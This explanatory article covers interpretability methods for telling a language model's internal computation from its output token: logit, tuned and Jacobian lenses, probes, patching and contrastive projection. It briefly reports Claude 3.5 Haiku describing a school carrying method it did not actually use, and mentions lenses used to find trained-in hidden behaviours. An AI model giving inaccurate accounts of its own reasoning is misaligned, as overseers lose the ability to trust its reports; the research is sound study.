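# Separating what a language model computes from the word it says

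## What is the difference between a model's computation and the word it says?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. At each step it produces one more token, appends it and repeats the process. A user normally sees only the tokens, but the model produces each one through a long calculation on vectors. Different calculations can produce the same token, and the same calculation can produce "large" in one conversation and "grand" in another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained models, have therefore had to develop methods for distinguishing the calculation from the word.

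Asking a model how it reached an answer does not reliably show what it computed, because the explanation is more text that the model generates token by token, just as it generated the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that one path estimates the sum roughly, another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When they asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it instead described the method taught in school, saying that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

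### From a prompt to a token

A tokenizer, a fixed program that runs before the model, splits the prompt "The opposite of small is" into tokens. GPT-2 is a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still experiment on because it is small. Its tokenizer splits this prompt into five tokens, one per word. The model then looks up a vector for each token. In the smallest version of GPT-2, each vector has 768 numbers, and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

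These vectors pass through a stack of layers, twelve of them in the smallest GPT-2. At every token position each layer adds two things to the vector that is already there. Attention brings in information from earlier positions. A small network known as an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms whatever has collected at that position. If h_l stands for the vector after layer l, then

h_l = h_(l−1) + attention_l + MLP_l

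The vector h_l is the hidden state of that position at that layer. Researchers also call it the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel that every component of the model reads from and writes to.

Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so the hidden state above "opposite" contains no information from "small", which comes two tokens later. The model can first combine the two words above "small". Everything the answer depends on must reach the last position, above "is", by the final layer.

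Only the final hidden state at that last position decides what comes next. The model multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the score of a token w is the dot product of its row u_w with the hidden state h:

logit(w) = u_w · h

This score is the token's logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. The program then takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. For this prompt, " large" and " big" are the obvious candidates, though an opening quotation mark would also be sensible.

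Because the hidden state is a sum, each logit is a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show how to split a token's logit into contributions from each MLP and each attention head (each layer has several heads working in parallel). This is useful, but it covers only direct contributions. If one head carries the meaning of "small" to the last position and a later MLP turns it into the idea of largeness, the head may add almost nothing directly to the logit of " large", even though the model would get the answer wrong without it.

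### Operation, operand, result and wording

Four things are easy to run together in this example. The operation is what the prompt asks the model to do, namely take the opposite. The operand is what it should do that to, "small". The result is an idea, largeness. The surface realization is the particular token that expresses the idea, such as " large". The same breakdown fits other prompts:

| Prompt | Operation | Operand | Result | Surface realization |
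|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite of small is | take the opposite | small | largeness | " large" or " big" |
| Le contraire de petit est | take the opposite | small | largeness | " grand" |
| 小的反义词是 | take the opposite | small | largeness | "大" |
| 2+2= | add | 2 and 2 | four | "4" |
| 2×2= | multiply | 2 and 2 | four | "4" |

Lindsey and colleagues use a similar scheme for the antonym prompts, with three parts: operation, operand and language. Language and the choice between synonyms are both aspects of surface realization.

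A model's computation differs from the word it says because the model often needs a result that it should not say. To complete the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it has to output 27, and the obvious way to get there is to compute 9 first without outputting it. In the antonym prompt, a milder case, a model that begins its answer with a quotation mark may already have computed the concept of largeness. Lindsey and colleagues therefore distinguish internal elements that represent a thing (such as Texas) from elements that push the model to say a word (such as "Austin").

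The table describes tasks, but a model may not carry out a task the way its description suggests. The sentence "the opposite of small is large" occurs often enough in ordinary text that a model could have memorised it, and could then complete it without a separate step of taking the opposite. A model could also use both memorisation and a general procedure, each adding to the same logit. Experiments are needed to determine whether an operation exists inside the model separately from its operand and its answer.

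### Many operations per token, many tokens per operation

The arithmetic rows show that different computations can lead to the same word. "4" follows 2+2, 2×2, 6−2, the question of how many legs a dog has, and any text from which the model can copy a 4. The same is true of harder problems. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) mentions two counting problems that have the same numerical answer, although one requires the formula for combinations and the other the formula for permutations.

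Conversely, the same antonym operation can produce " large", " big", " grand" or "大". Ferrando and colleagues note that tokens with equivalent meanings compete for probability. If " big" takes half of it, " large" will look weak even though the model still handles opposites correctly. The probability of a single token can therefore be a misleading measure of the model. Likewise, a prompt change that moves probability from " large" to " big" changes only the wording.

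Tokens also don't match up with words. "Black" begins both "black hole" and "black coffee", an example from Gong and colleagues, so a model that has just produced "black" could be writing either phrase. The same problem occurs with numbers. If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, "5" is the whole answer to 3+2 but only the first token of the answer to 347+231, which is 578. If the tokenizer has a single token for 578, the model must settle all three digits at once. The tokenizer therefore affects how much of the sum the model must have finished when it produces the first token.

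### Why neither the output nor the hidden state settles the matter

The output "4" alone doesn't show whether a model added 2 and 2 or multiplied them. The prompt helps, since it contains the plus sign, and further prompts help more. A model that answers 3+3 with 6 and 3×3 with 9 is evidently treating the two signs differently. But such tests show which task the model can perform, not how it performs it. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute in radically different ways, one by a method that generalises and the other by a brittle shortcut. For example, a list of memorised antonyms and a general way of taking opposites give the same answers for every adjective on the list. Their answers differ only on words outside the list, so a tester has to know which words those are to tell the two methods apart.

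The natural next move is to look inside, at the hidden states. The trouble there is that one vector does several jobs. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, trace this to the way models learn. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. The calculation at position i affects the loss at that position, and through attention it also affects the loss at every later position. If ℓ_j stands for the loss at position j, then the training signal that reaches position i is, up to a constant factor,

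∇ℓ_i + Σ ∇ℓ_j, summed over all j > i

The term ∇ℓ_i trains the hidden state to predict the next token, and the sum trains it to store whatever later positions will need, so the state ends up mixing prediction and memory. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) concludes that this makes it hard to tell with standard interpretability tools which computation serves which role. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) warns that a readout through the unembedding mostly shows the next token and can hide content that the position stores for later.

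The same formula applies to the digits of 578. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) proposes a "minimal computation hypothesis", that a model computes only what the current token requires. At the equals sign, the loss for the current token depends on the probability the model gives "5", not on whether it has already computed the 7 and the 8. The hypothesis is rightly limited to direct pressure, because the sum in the formula also allows indirect pressure. A model that computed the 7 early could pass it forward through attention and predict the next token better. So the hidden state that produces "5" might contain only the first digit or all three, and the output would be the same.

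The hidden state h does not divide cleanly into a computation and an output. The part of h that lies along u_w raises the logit of the token w, and when w is the token about to be produced, that part is the output component. The remainder mixes the operand, the language, the grammar, the position in the sentence, and the scores of all the other tokens. In the smallest GPT-2, the unembedding has 50,257 rows for only 768 numbers, so practically any change to the final hidden state changes the score of some token. We therefore can't expect to find the operation by itself in any part of that state.

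### Information that is present and information that is used

Researchers have several basic tools for studying the computation further, and these differ in what they can establish. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) describes the most important difference, which is between the information a hidden state encodes and the information the model actually uses. For example, the hidden state above "small" may well encode that the word has five letters, but the model doesn't need this to find the word's opposite.

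A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from hidden states, such as whether a prompt asks for an opposite or a synonym. If a simple probe succeeds on prompts outside its training data, the hidden states contain information correlated with that property. This is evidence only that the information is present, because later layers may not use it. Barez and colleagues, for example, mention information left over from earlier processing.

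Even the claim that a model's activations represent the operation needs care, because a probe can use any cue that predicts the label. Products are usually bigger than sums, so a probe that separates addition prompts from multiplication prompts might be detecting the size of the upcoming answer rather than the operation. Much of the difficulty in this field comes from data like this, in which the operation and the answer vary together.

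Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. The researcher runs the model on two prompts and replaces a hidden state in the first run with the one from the same place in the second. If the output shifts towards the second prompt's answer, the transplanted state contained something the rest of the model uses. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), following earlier methodological work, treats such a result as evidence that the state contributes causally under one particular set-up, not as a full account of the model's algorithm.

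A researcher can also test whether a model uses information by removing it. In amnesic probing, the researcher deletes the part of the hidden state that lies along the direction a probe has found, then checks whether the model does worse. A drop in performance suggests the model was using the information. If nothing changes, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

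Steering means adding a vector to a model's hidden states to change what the model does. For example, one might add the average difference between hidden states on antonym prompts and on synonym prompts, and see whether the model starts to give opposites where it would have given synonyms. If it does, the model responds to that direction, but this doesn't show whether it relies on the direction without steering. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers a behaviour may not be the only representation of it, or a complete one.

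A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers label it (as "antonyms" or "French", for example) by looking at the texts that activate it. An active feature is evidence that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) stresses that neither accurate rebuilding nor a readable label guarantees that a feature has a causal role. To test for one, researchers have to suppress the feature or force it on and check whether the output changes.

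Interventions are stronger evidence than readings, but they rest on assumptions of their own. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists several that papers tend to leave unstated, including the assumption that a patch has not activated a parallel circuit that was inactive in the normal run. It sums up the problem as "Validation is not identification", meaning that a measured effect does not by itself show which mechanism produced it.

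Patching can change a model's output without showing how the model computed it. Suppose a model completes "The opposite of hot is" with " cold". If we copy its final hidden state at "is" into the run on "The opposite of small is", the second run will also favour " cold", because the logits depend only on that state. The causal effect is as large as possible, but we learn nothing about how the model finds opposites, because the patch only transferred a finished answer. If we instead copy a hidden state from a middle layer, the output may again change to " cold", but we can't tell from that word which of two things happened. The patch may have transferred the operand "hot", to which the second run then applied its own antonym operation, or it may have transferred an answer that was already complete.

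## Can a hidden state be read for more than the next word?

Reading a patched hidden state is the obvious way to find out whether it contained the operand "hot" or the finished answer " cold". Researchers have several methods for this, called lenses, which translate a hidden state from the middle of the model into a ranked list of tokens. The main lenses differ in how they account for the layers that the state has not yet passed through, which affects whether the list shows what the model is computing or only the word it is about to output.

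### The logit lens

The simplest lens comes from a 2020 blog post by a writer who goes by nostalgebraist. A model normally applies its unembedding W_U only to the final hidden state. The logit lens applies it to the hidden state h_l of an earlier layer:

logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

Here "norm" is the model's own rescaling step, applied just before the unembedding. The Hugging Face community article *J-Space* (2026) explains that the list contains the tokens the model would rank highest if the remaining layers added nothing to h_l.

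The article tests this on Gemma 3 4B, a small open Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers, the list contained words like "been", "not" and "a", which fit the grammar but little else. "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The word "spider" isn't in the prompt and would be an odd way to continue it, so the lens did recover something besides the next word, though only in the later layers.

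The lateness probably has to do with the method's assumption that a middle layer stores an idea along the same direction the unembedding uses for the corresponding word. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that a model doesn't have to do this, since only the last layers must line up with W_U. It also cites Belrose and colleagues, who found that the logit lens is biased towards certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. A meaningless list from the logit lens is therefore poor evidence that the hidden state is empty.

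### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues responded by fitting a separate translation for each layer. Their tuned lens multiplies the hidden state by a matrix A_l and adds a constant vector b_l before the unembedding:

tuned lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

They chose A_l and b_l to bring this distribution as close as possible to the model's final output. This works well for learning early what the model will say. According to Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, it works badly for finding out what the model computes on the way. One of their test prompts requires the model to get from a description to Mars and from Mars to the answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards. "Mars" appeared at some layers, but ranked below predictions of the output.

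They call this skipping ahead, and it results from how the lens is fitted. Any clue in an early hidden state about the kind of word coming, such as a sign that it will be a colour, helps to predict the output, so the fitted lens uses it. Nothing in the fit favours a token for an intermediate step that the model won't say. In the earliest layers, the tuned lens hardly depends on the hidden state. Its advantage over the logit lens there came from the constant b_l, a vector that is the same for every input. When Gurnee and colleagues removed b_l, the two lenses' readouts in those layers became almost identical.

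### The Jacobian lens

In the same paper, which Anthropic released in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens. It relies on the effects of small changes. Suppose we nudge the hidden state at layer l and position t. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final hidden state at position t and, through attention, at later positions t′. For a very small nudge the shift is proportional to the nudge, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian gives the proportions. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix:

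J_l = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t ]

The average E runs over a thousand passages of ordinary text, over the positions t in each, and over every position t′ from t onwards. (In the released code, Petrowitsch and colleagues note, the later positions are summed.) This gives one fixed matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers still to come:

Jacobian lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

If J_l is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens again.

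A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the way that prompt uses an idea. Averaging over many unrelated passages is meant to separate the two. Suppose a hidden state contains the idea of a spider. Strengthening that idea makes "eight" more likely in a prompt that asks how many legs the animal has, and "spider" more likely in a prompt about what is hanging in the corner of the room. In the average, the effect on "eight" should mostly disappear because few passages ask about legs, while the effect on "spider" recurs wherever the model might mention the animal. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose comments Anthropic invited and published in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), call the averaging "the conceptual heart of the method".

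Neel Nanda leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic also commissioned, he gives a different reason for the advantage over the tuned lens. When a model is processing something about basketball, a fitted map picks up everything that tends to follow, including ideas that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative describes an infinitesimal change, which is too small to set off that further processing. This is probably part of the explanation, but the averaging is still needed, because even a tiny push towards "spider" can make "eight" more likely if the prompt is about legs.

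Averaging has a cost, however. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them, and in four open models they found that it often doesn't. They then worked out which directions survive. For a direction v of length 1, the strength with which the averaged matrix passes it on is a product of three factors:

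‖J_l v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The factor a(v) is the average size of the effect of a nudge along v on the final hidden states. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. ρ_τ(v) is high if the effect stays the same across later positions, and ρ_c(v) is high if it stays the same across contexts. So a direction can have large effects everywhere and still almost vanish from the lens if those effects point different ways in different contexts and cancel.

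This matters for telling an operation from its result. A representation of "take the opposite" should push the model towards " large" when the operand is "small" and towards " cold" when it is "hot". Because these effects differ from prompt to prompt, averaging should remove most of them and leave the model's readiness to say a word like "opposite". When the model answers the antonym question in Chinese, both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens give "opposite" at earlier layers than "big" or "large". But this shows only that the model could name the operation, not that the lens has detected the operation itself.

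### Do the lenses recover intermediate steps?

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. In each prompt, the model has to work out a known concept that is neither in the text nor the next token. The researchers measured how often each lens ranked that concept near the top at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and word associations, and substantial on multilingual prompts, multi-step arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on word associations and rhymes.

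They also tested whether the directions affect the model's output. On two-step questions, deleting the Jacobian lens direction for the intermediate concept disturbed the output about twice as much as deleting the direction from either of the other lenses. Replacing "spider" with "ant" along these directions changed the model's answer to a question about legs from 8 to 6.

However, the lenses ranked in the reverse order at predicting the model's actual next token. The tuned lens was the best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the uncorrected logit lens through most of the network. So the lens that was generally worst at predicting the next word was the best at showing what the model computed before it. This is fairly direct evidence that a hidden state's information about the next word is distinct from its information about those earlier computations.

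It is less clear how much of this is due to the Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues tried several variants and describe their qualitative results as robust to the choice. Nanda concludes from the same comparisons that most of the gain came from including later positions, since variants that count only the effect on the present position were only slightly better than the logit lens on the numerical tests. That makes sense, because an idea like "basketball" above the name "Michael Jordan" is unlikely to be the next word but quite likely to come up soon. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan et al., 2026) finds that the signal in the averaged matrix is concentrated on short distances and on few positions, which suggests that the lens mostly picks up effects not far beyond the next word.

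### From noise to ideas to the next token

Gurnee and colleagues did most of their work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, and give depth as a percentage from the first layer (0) to the last (100). In roughly the first third, the Jacobian lens readouts are noise. From about 38% to about 92%, the readouts contain recognisable and often abstract concepts, and the same concept tends to stay at the top over several neighbouring positions. In the last few layers, the readouts switch to the token the model is about to produce.

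In one experiment, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on evaluating 3² − 2. They read the hidden states at "ook", a fragment in the middle of "crookedly". At successively higher layers, the words they read included "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven", along with "answer" and "equals". In the final layers, they read "edly", the fragment that completes the word. The model output only the copied sentence.

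At that one position the model held a topic, an intermediate result and a final result, none of which it was about to say. The prompt doesn't contain "nine" or "seven", so the model must have computed them, whether because of the instruction or simply because the expression was there. "Arithmetic" could just be an echo of the instruction, because Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept in passing can bring it into the readout almost as strongly as telling the model to think about it. They repeated the test with many expressions and found the target in a substantial share of trials, more often in larger models, and almost never when the prompt gave no such instruction.

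Readouts from successive layers can also show the order of steps in a calculation. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49. In its readouts, 21 reached the top of the list first, around 71% of the way through the layers. 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and 49 got there only in the final layers. Activation patching, which doesn't use the lens, put the steps at the same depths. Nanda found this among the more convincing results in the paper, partly because of that second method.

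The noisy first third is harder to interpret. Those layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words yet, or they may contain plenty in a form that the averaged Jacobian can't translate because so many layers lie between them and the output. Gurnee and colleagues leave this open, but they ran one relevant test that doesn't use the lens. They replaced the input vector of a country name with a blend of two countries, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", and varied the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it stayed close to one country or the other and flipped abruptly between them. So the model does change at about the depth where the readouts become legible, although the test doesn't show whether earlier layers contain ideas that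 the lens misses.

The upper boundary is less clearly defined. They chose it by looking at where the statistics change, and acknowledge having no principled definition that separates hidden states used for further computation from those that drive the output. The next token sometimes appears in the middle layers too.

### What the readout leaves out

Every lens of this kind can only return tokens from the vocabulary. The concept of a prompt injection (text planted to hijack a model) comes out as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put the two together. The tokens also come without structure. If a list contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", the list doesn't show which is the operand and which is the result, and we fill that in because we know the question. Gurnee and colleagues add that they can't interpret some readouts at all, and can't tell whether those are noise or content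 that nobody has recognised.

The Jacobian lens also accounts for only a small part of a hidden state. It assigns one direction to each token, and since there are more tokens than dimensions, these directions together can reproduce practically any hidden state. To keep "the part the lens can read" meaningful, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few directions at a time, typically up to 25, and call the set of states that can be built this way the J-space. With that restriction, the token directions explain at most about 10% of the variance in hidden states beyond what the same number of random directions explains. The rest includes a lot of grammar and bookkeeping.

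The lens may read more or less than a tenth of what the model is computing, because variance measures only how much hidden states differ from each other along a direction, and the model may depend heavily on a direction along which they differ little. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction favoured by the averaging can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. Gurnee and colleagues found that a component with little of the variance can have a large effect on the model's answer. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of, say, a sport and then name it, and tried to swap its choice for another by altering its hidden states. They built a vector for each concept without using the lens, and split it into the part inside the J-space, which held a median of 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part brought the new item into the model's five most likely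 answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at equal strength.

The difference is striking, but the test is biased towards the small part, because the lens selects directions by their effect on words and the model has to answer the test with a word. The test measures only what the model can report, and a model can also use information it can't report.

The clearest case is line wrapping. When a model continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to track roughly how many characters the current line contains to put the line break in the right place. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages of this kind with three different tasks. In one example, when the model just had to continue the text, it broke the line at about the right column, and the readout showed no numbers at any position in the prompt. When they asked for the length of a line, it answered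 "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions. When they asked only for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never had to output one.

They then changed the hidden states so that every count in the forties became the corresponding count in the sixties. The reported length changed to "65" and the first letter to "S", but the line break stayed where it was. Eleven passages gave the same pattern. So the model broke the line using a character count in some form that the Jacobian lens didn't detect and the intervention didn't change. Exchanging the language of a passage likewise changed what the model said about the language but not the language it wrote in. A model may therefore be using a concept even when it is missing from the readout.

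### A count that the model doesn't report

The opposite mistake is to assume that a model can use any information found in its hidden state. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked small models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats the word ten times. Llama-3.2-1B, an open model from Meta with sixteen layers, always output 8. Using lists of three to fifteen apples, Venkatesh trained a probe at each layer to predict the number of apples from the hidden state at the last token. From the first layer onwards, the probes explained more than 99% of the variation in the count, including at the layers where the wrong answer formed.

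Applied to the same states just before layer 14, the logit lens gave 12 as the top number for every list length tested, from seven apples to fifteen. The MLP in that layer then changed the top number to 8 for every list of eight or more. A probe can use any direction that helps it predict the count, whereas the logit lens uses only the directions that W_U assigns to number tokens. The count was available to the probe but seemingly had no influence along the number-token directions.

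Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the count correctly and that a late MLP overwrites it. The pattern also held in Llama-3.2-3B, which output 14, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In all three models, the decisive MLP was 85–93% of the way through the network.

The follow-up experiments give some reason to doubt that the evidence shows a correct count being computed and then changed by a late MLP. When Venkatesh switched off the MLP in layer 14 of the 1B model, the answer for nine to eleven apples was still 8, and for twelve or fifteen apples it became 16. If the model had already computed the correct count, we would expect it to appear at least sometimes. The 3B model fits that explanation better. Replacing the output of its late MLP with an average from another task moved the answer for ten apples from 14 to 11, which is closer but still wrong.

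Another problem is that each extra "apple" makes the prompt exactly one token longer, so a probe that picked up the prompt's length would predict the count just as well. The hidden states clearly contain enough information to calculate the number of apples, but thirteen prompts that differ only in length can't show whether the model itself has counted them.

### Outside assessments of the Jacobian lens

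Nanda accepts the two main technical claims of Gurnee and colleagues, that models keep intermediate results in a kind of shared working memory and that the Jacobian lens reads it better than the logit lens. Nanda's team reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with an average over only 25 passages. But Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and recommends it more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. Nanda also doubts that a model's concepts match its vocabulary one to one. For instance, a model whose tokenizer splits numbers into digits may well have a direction for twenty-two but no token for it.

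Petrowitsch and colleagues tested whether the Jacobian lens could help identify hidden behaviours they had trained into copies of a small Qwen model. They compared the weights before and after training and used lenses to turn the main differences into tokens, hoping to see a word that names the behaviour. Within single layers, the Jacobian lens typically ranked that word higher than the logit lens did in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely helped once they combined the layers, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many of them. Those tokens look like the false positives Nanda expected, although here the lens was applied to differences between weights rather than to hidden states in the middle of a calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's refined version, the J++-lens, improved the ranking in all 12 settings. It averages over groups of similar hidden states separately and weights the groups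 by how well they reveal known intermediate steps, so unlike the original it needs labelled examples.

The harshest criticism concerns consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think underlies conscious access in humans. Erik Hoel objects in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* that the J-space is unfalsifiable as a way of tracking consciousness. Even if he is right, researchers can still use the lens to look for intermediate results, such as a 9 on the way to a 7. Hoel also criticises the method on the grounds that the older logit lens already captures much of the same structure, a point the newsletter piece *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory* summarises. Gurnee and colleagues agree, and call the logit lens very useful in practice. The case for the newer lens depends on its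 results in earlier layers and on the kinds of prompt where it did much better.

Nanda also distinguishes finding the variables in a computation from finding the algorithm that connects them, and says the Jacobian lens finds only the variables. In the copying experiment, we would expect "nine" followed by "seven" if the model squared 3 and then subtracted 2. We would expect the same two words if it had multiplied 3 by 3 or had memorised that 3² is 9.

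## How can an answer shared by two prompts be subtracted away?

A lens applied to a single hidden state tends to return the token the model is about to say, especially in the last layers. A matched-output contrast reduces this effect by comparing two prompts that lead to the same next token. Both hidden states should contain a component that promotes that token, so subtracting one state from the other should remove most of it. The remainder reflects something the model did differently with the two prompts.

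Tuomi developed the idea into a procedure called contrastive projection and applied it mostly to Phi-2, an open Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. The researcher runs the model on prompts A and B, takes the hidden states at the same position and layer, subtracts them, and only then applies the unembedding:

Δh = h_A − h_B

Δlogit(w) = u_w · Δh

The highest-scoring tokens are those the model favours more under prompt A than under prompt B, and the lowest-scoring are those it favours more under B. The method requires no training, and the arithmetic isn't new. Steering vectors come from the same subtraction, and Tuomi credits Du and colleagues with having already read such a difference through the logit lens. Much of what Tuomi adds concerns the choice of prompts, which matters because subtraction removes only what is actually the same in both.

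### A worked example

Imagine a model with three tokens, "is", "place" and "money", whose unembedding rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Leave aside the rescaling step for now. Two prompts give these hidden states:

A = 9·is + 2·place

B = 9·is + 2·money

The logit lens puts "is" first for both. Their difference doesn't contain "is" at all:

A − B = 2·place − 2·money

Now suppose B contains a little less of the shared answer, so that B = 7·is + 2·money. Then

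A − B = 2·is + 2·place − 2·money

and "is" returns, tied with "place" at the top of the list. With 5·is in B, it would be first on its own. Yet both prompts still predict "is", A with a probability of 99.9% and B (in the version with 7·is) with 99.2%. Softmax squeezes large differences between logits into tiny differences between probabilities when one token dominates. So two prompts can have the same top token, at almost the same probability, and the answer may still not cancel.

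A perfect match would be useless in the final layer, however. If two final hidden states gave every token the same probability, their difference would shift all the logits equally, so it could not be used to rank the tokens. In that layer, the information in a matched contrast comes from the scores of tokens that the model is not about to produce after either prompt.

### Choosing the two prompts

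Tuomi recommends that both prompts start with the same few words, end in the same token at the position being read, and lead to the same next token.

Starting both prompts with the same words keeps the difference between them away from the first token, where Phi-2's hidden state is much larger than elsewhere. At layer 8 its length was 941 at the first token and about 45 at other positions. In a pair of prompts about a hot dog and a cold dog, Tuomi changed "The" to "the" at the start of one prompt only, and the highest food word at layer 20 dropped nine places. Putting "My grandmother said that" in front of both prompts moved a food word to the top. The readout showed food clearly in every version by layer 24, so the mismatch distorted the readout in the middle layers, which researchers most want to examine.

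The token at the position being read matters because the early layers process it heavily. Tuomi contrasted reading a novel with watching a lecture, in sentences that ended by calling the experience extremely "boring" or "dull". When both sentences ended in "dull", the word list for the difference vector had "novels" and "literary" on one side and "lectures" and "seminar" on the other. When one ended in "dull" and the other in "boring", the vector's length in the first layer was about 30 instead of 3 to 5, and word endings such as "ers" and "ly" filled the list. Although the two adjectives mean almost the same thing, using different ones hid the contrast between the novel and the lecture until the last few layers.

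Subtraction removes the answer because the two prompts must share a next token. Tuomi illustrates this with "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan". Phi-2 predicts "is" after both prompts, but its predictions differ once "is" is added.

| Position read | Next token | Capital minus currency | Currency minus capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Japan" | "is" in both | location, capitals, city | currencies, denomination, devalue |
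| "is" | different | Tokyo, London, Paris, Beijing | yen, dollar, yuan |

At "Japan", the late layers contrast place words with money words. At "is", they show possible answers. It makes sense that London and Paris appear, because both prompts mention Japan, so much of what is specific to Japan cancels too. When France replaced Japan, the money words were just as clear but the place words were noisier.

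According to Tuomi, the first row shows how the model applies a relation (capital of, currency of) and the second shows the answer that the relation produces. The evidence for the second claim is better. The words "capital" and "currency" are in the prompts, and attention can carry them forward to "Japan", so a hidden state that only tracked the topic would also favour "capitals" or "currencies". The contrast shows that the model holds information about the question at a position where it is about to output only "is", but not that it has begun to apply the relation to Japan. Tuomi notes that the difference is specific to one country, and suggests averaging over many countries to isolate the relation itself.

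The prompts "2+2=" and "2×2=", with a shared opening, are an ideal pair because they have the same operands, last token and answer. But their operator signs still differ, so a difference that reads as "plus" versus "times" could reflect two calculations or just information retained about which sign was in the prompt.

### Subtracting an average

When there is no good second prompt, one can instead subtract a baseline, the average hidden state of many unrelated texts of the same length, read at the same position. This also corrects the logit lens's bias towards certain tokens, because a bias shared by every text is also in the average. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) reports a failure that is harder to correct. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the logit lens often returned the token the model had most recently read, in more than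 half the layers. Subtracting the baseline cancels this repeated token only if the baseline texts end in it too.

For a prompt about food, Tuomi subtracted the average over 100 English sentences. At layer 24, the ordinary logit lens gave "not", "more" and "a", while the top word after subtraction was "delicious". At layer 20, though, the list after subtraction still began with "not" and "made". Subtracting an average removes what is common to English prose, while subtracting a matched prompt also removes what the two prompts share. The averaged texts should at least be in the same style as the prompt, since an average over code and web markup leaves more noise.

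Between the two methods lies averaging over several contrasts. Tuomi compares one prompt with several partners, all of which differ from it in the intended way but also in various incidental ways. If s is the intended difference and e_i is the incidental one in contrast i, then the average of N contrasts is

s + (e_1 + … + e_N) / N

When the incidental differences are unrelated, averaging shrinks them by a factor of about √N but leaves s the same size, so it can bring out faint content. Tuomi estimates that in Phi-2, a token's direction must account for about 0.9% of the squared length of Δh before the token stands out from chance.

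However, averaging the differences is the same as subtracting the partners' average from h_A, so anything peculiar to prompt A remains in the result, whether or not the researcher meant to study it. To isolate what "capital of" contributes, we would have to vary the country in A as well as the partners. Tuomi tried the averaging on six cases and doesn't know how many partners are enough in general.

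### Normalization, and differences without a word

The worked example left out the rescaling that a model performs before the unembedding. This step divides each hidden state by a measure of its size, so rescaling two states and then subtracting them gives a different result from subtracting them as they are. Take the version with 9·is in A and 7·is in B. A has a length of about 9.2 and B of about 7.3. Dividing each state by its own length first gives

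A/9.2 − B/7.3 ≈ 0.01·is + 0.22·place − 0.27·money

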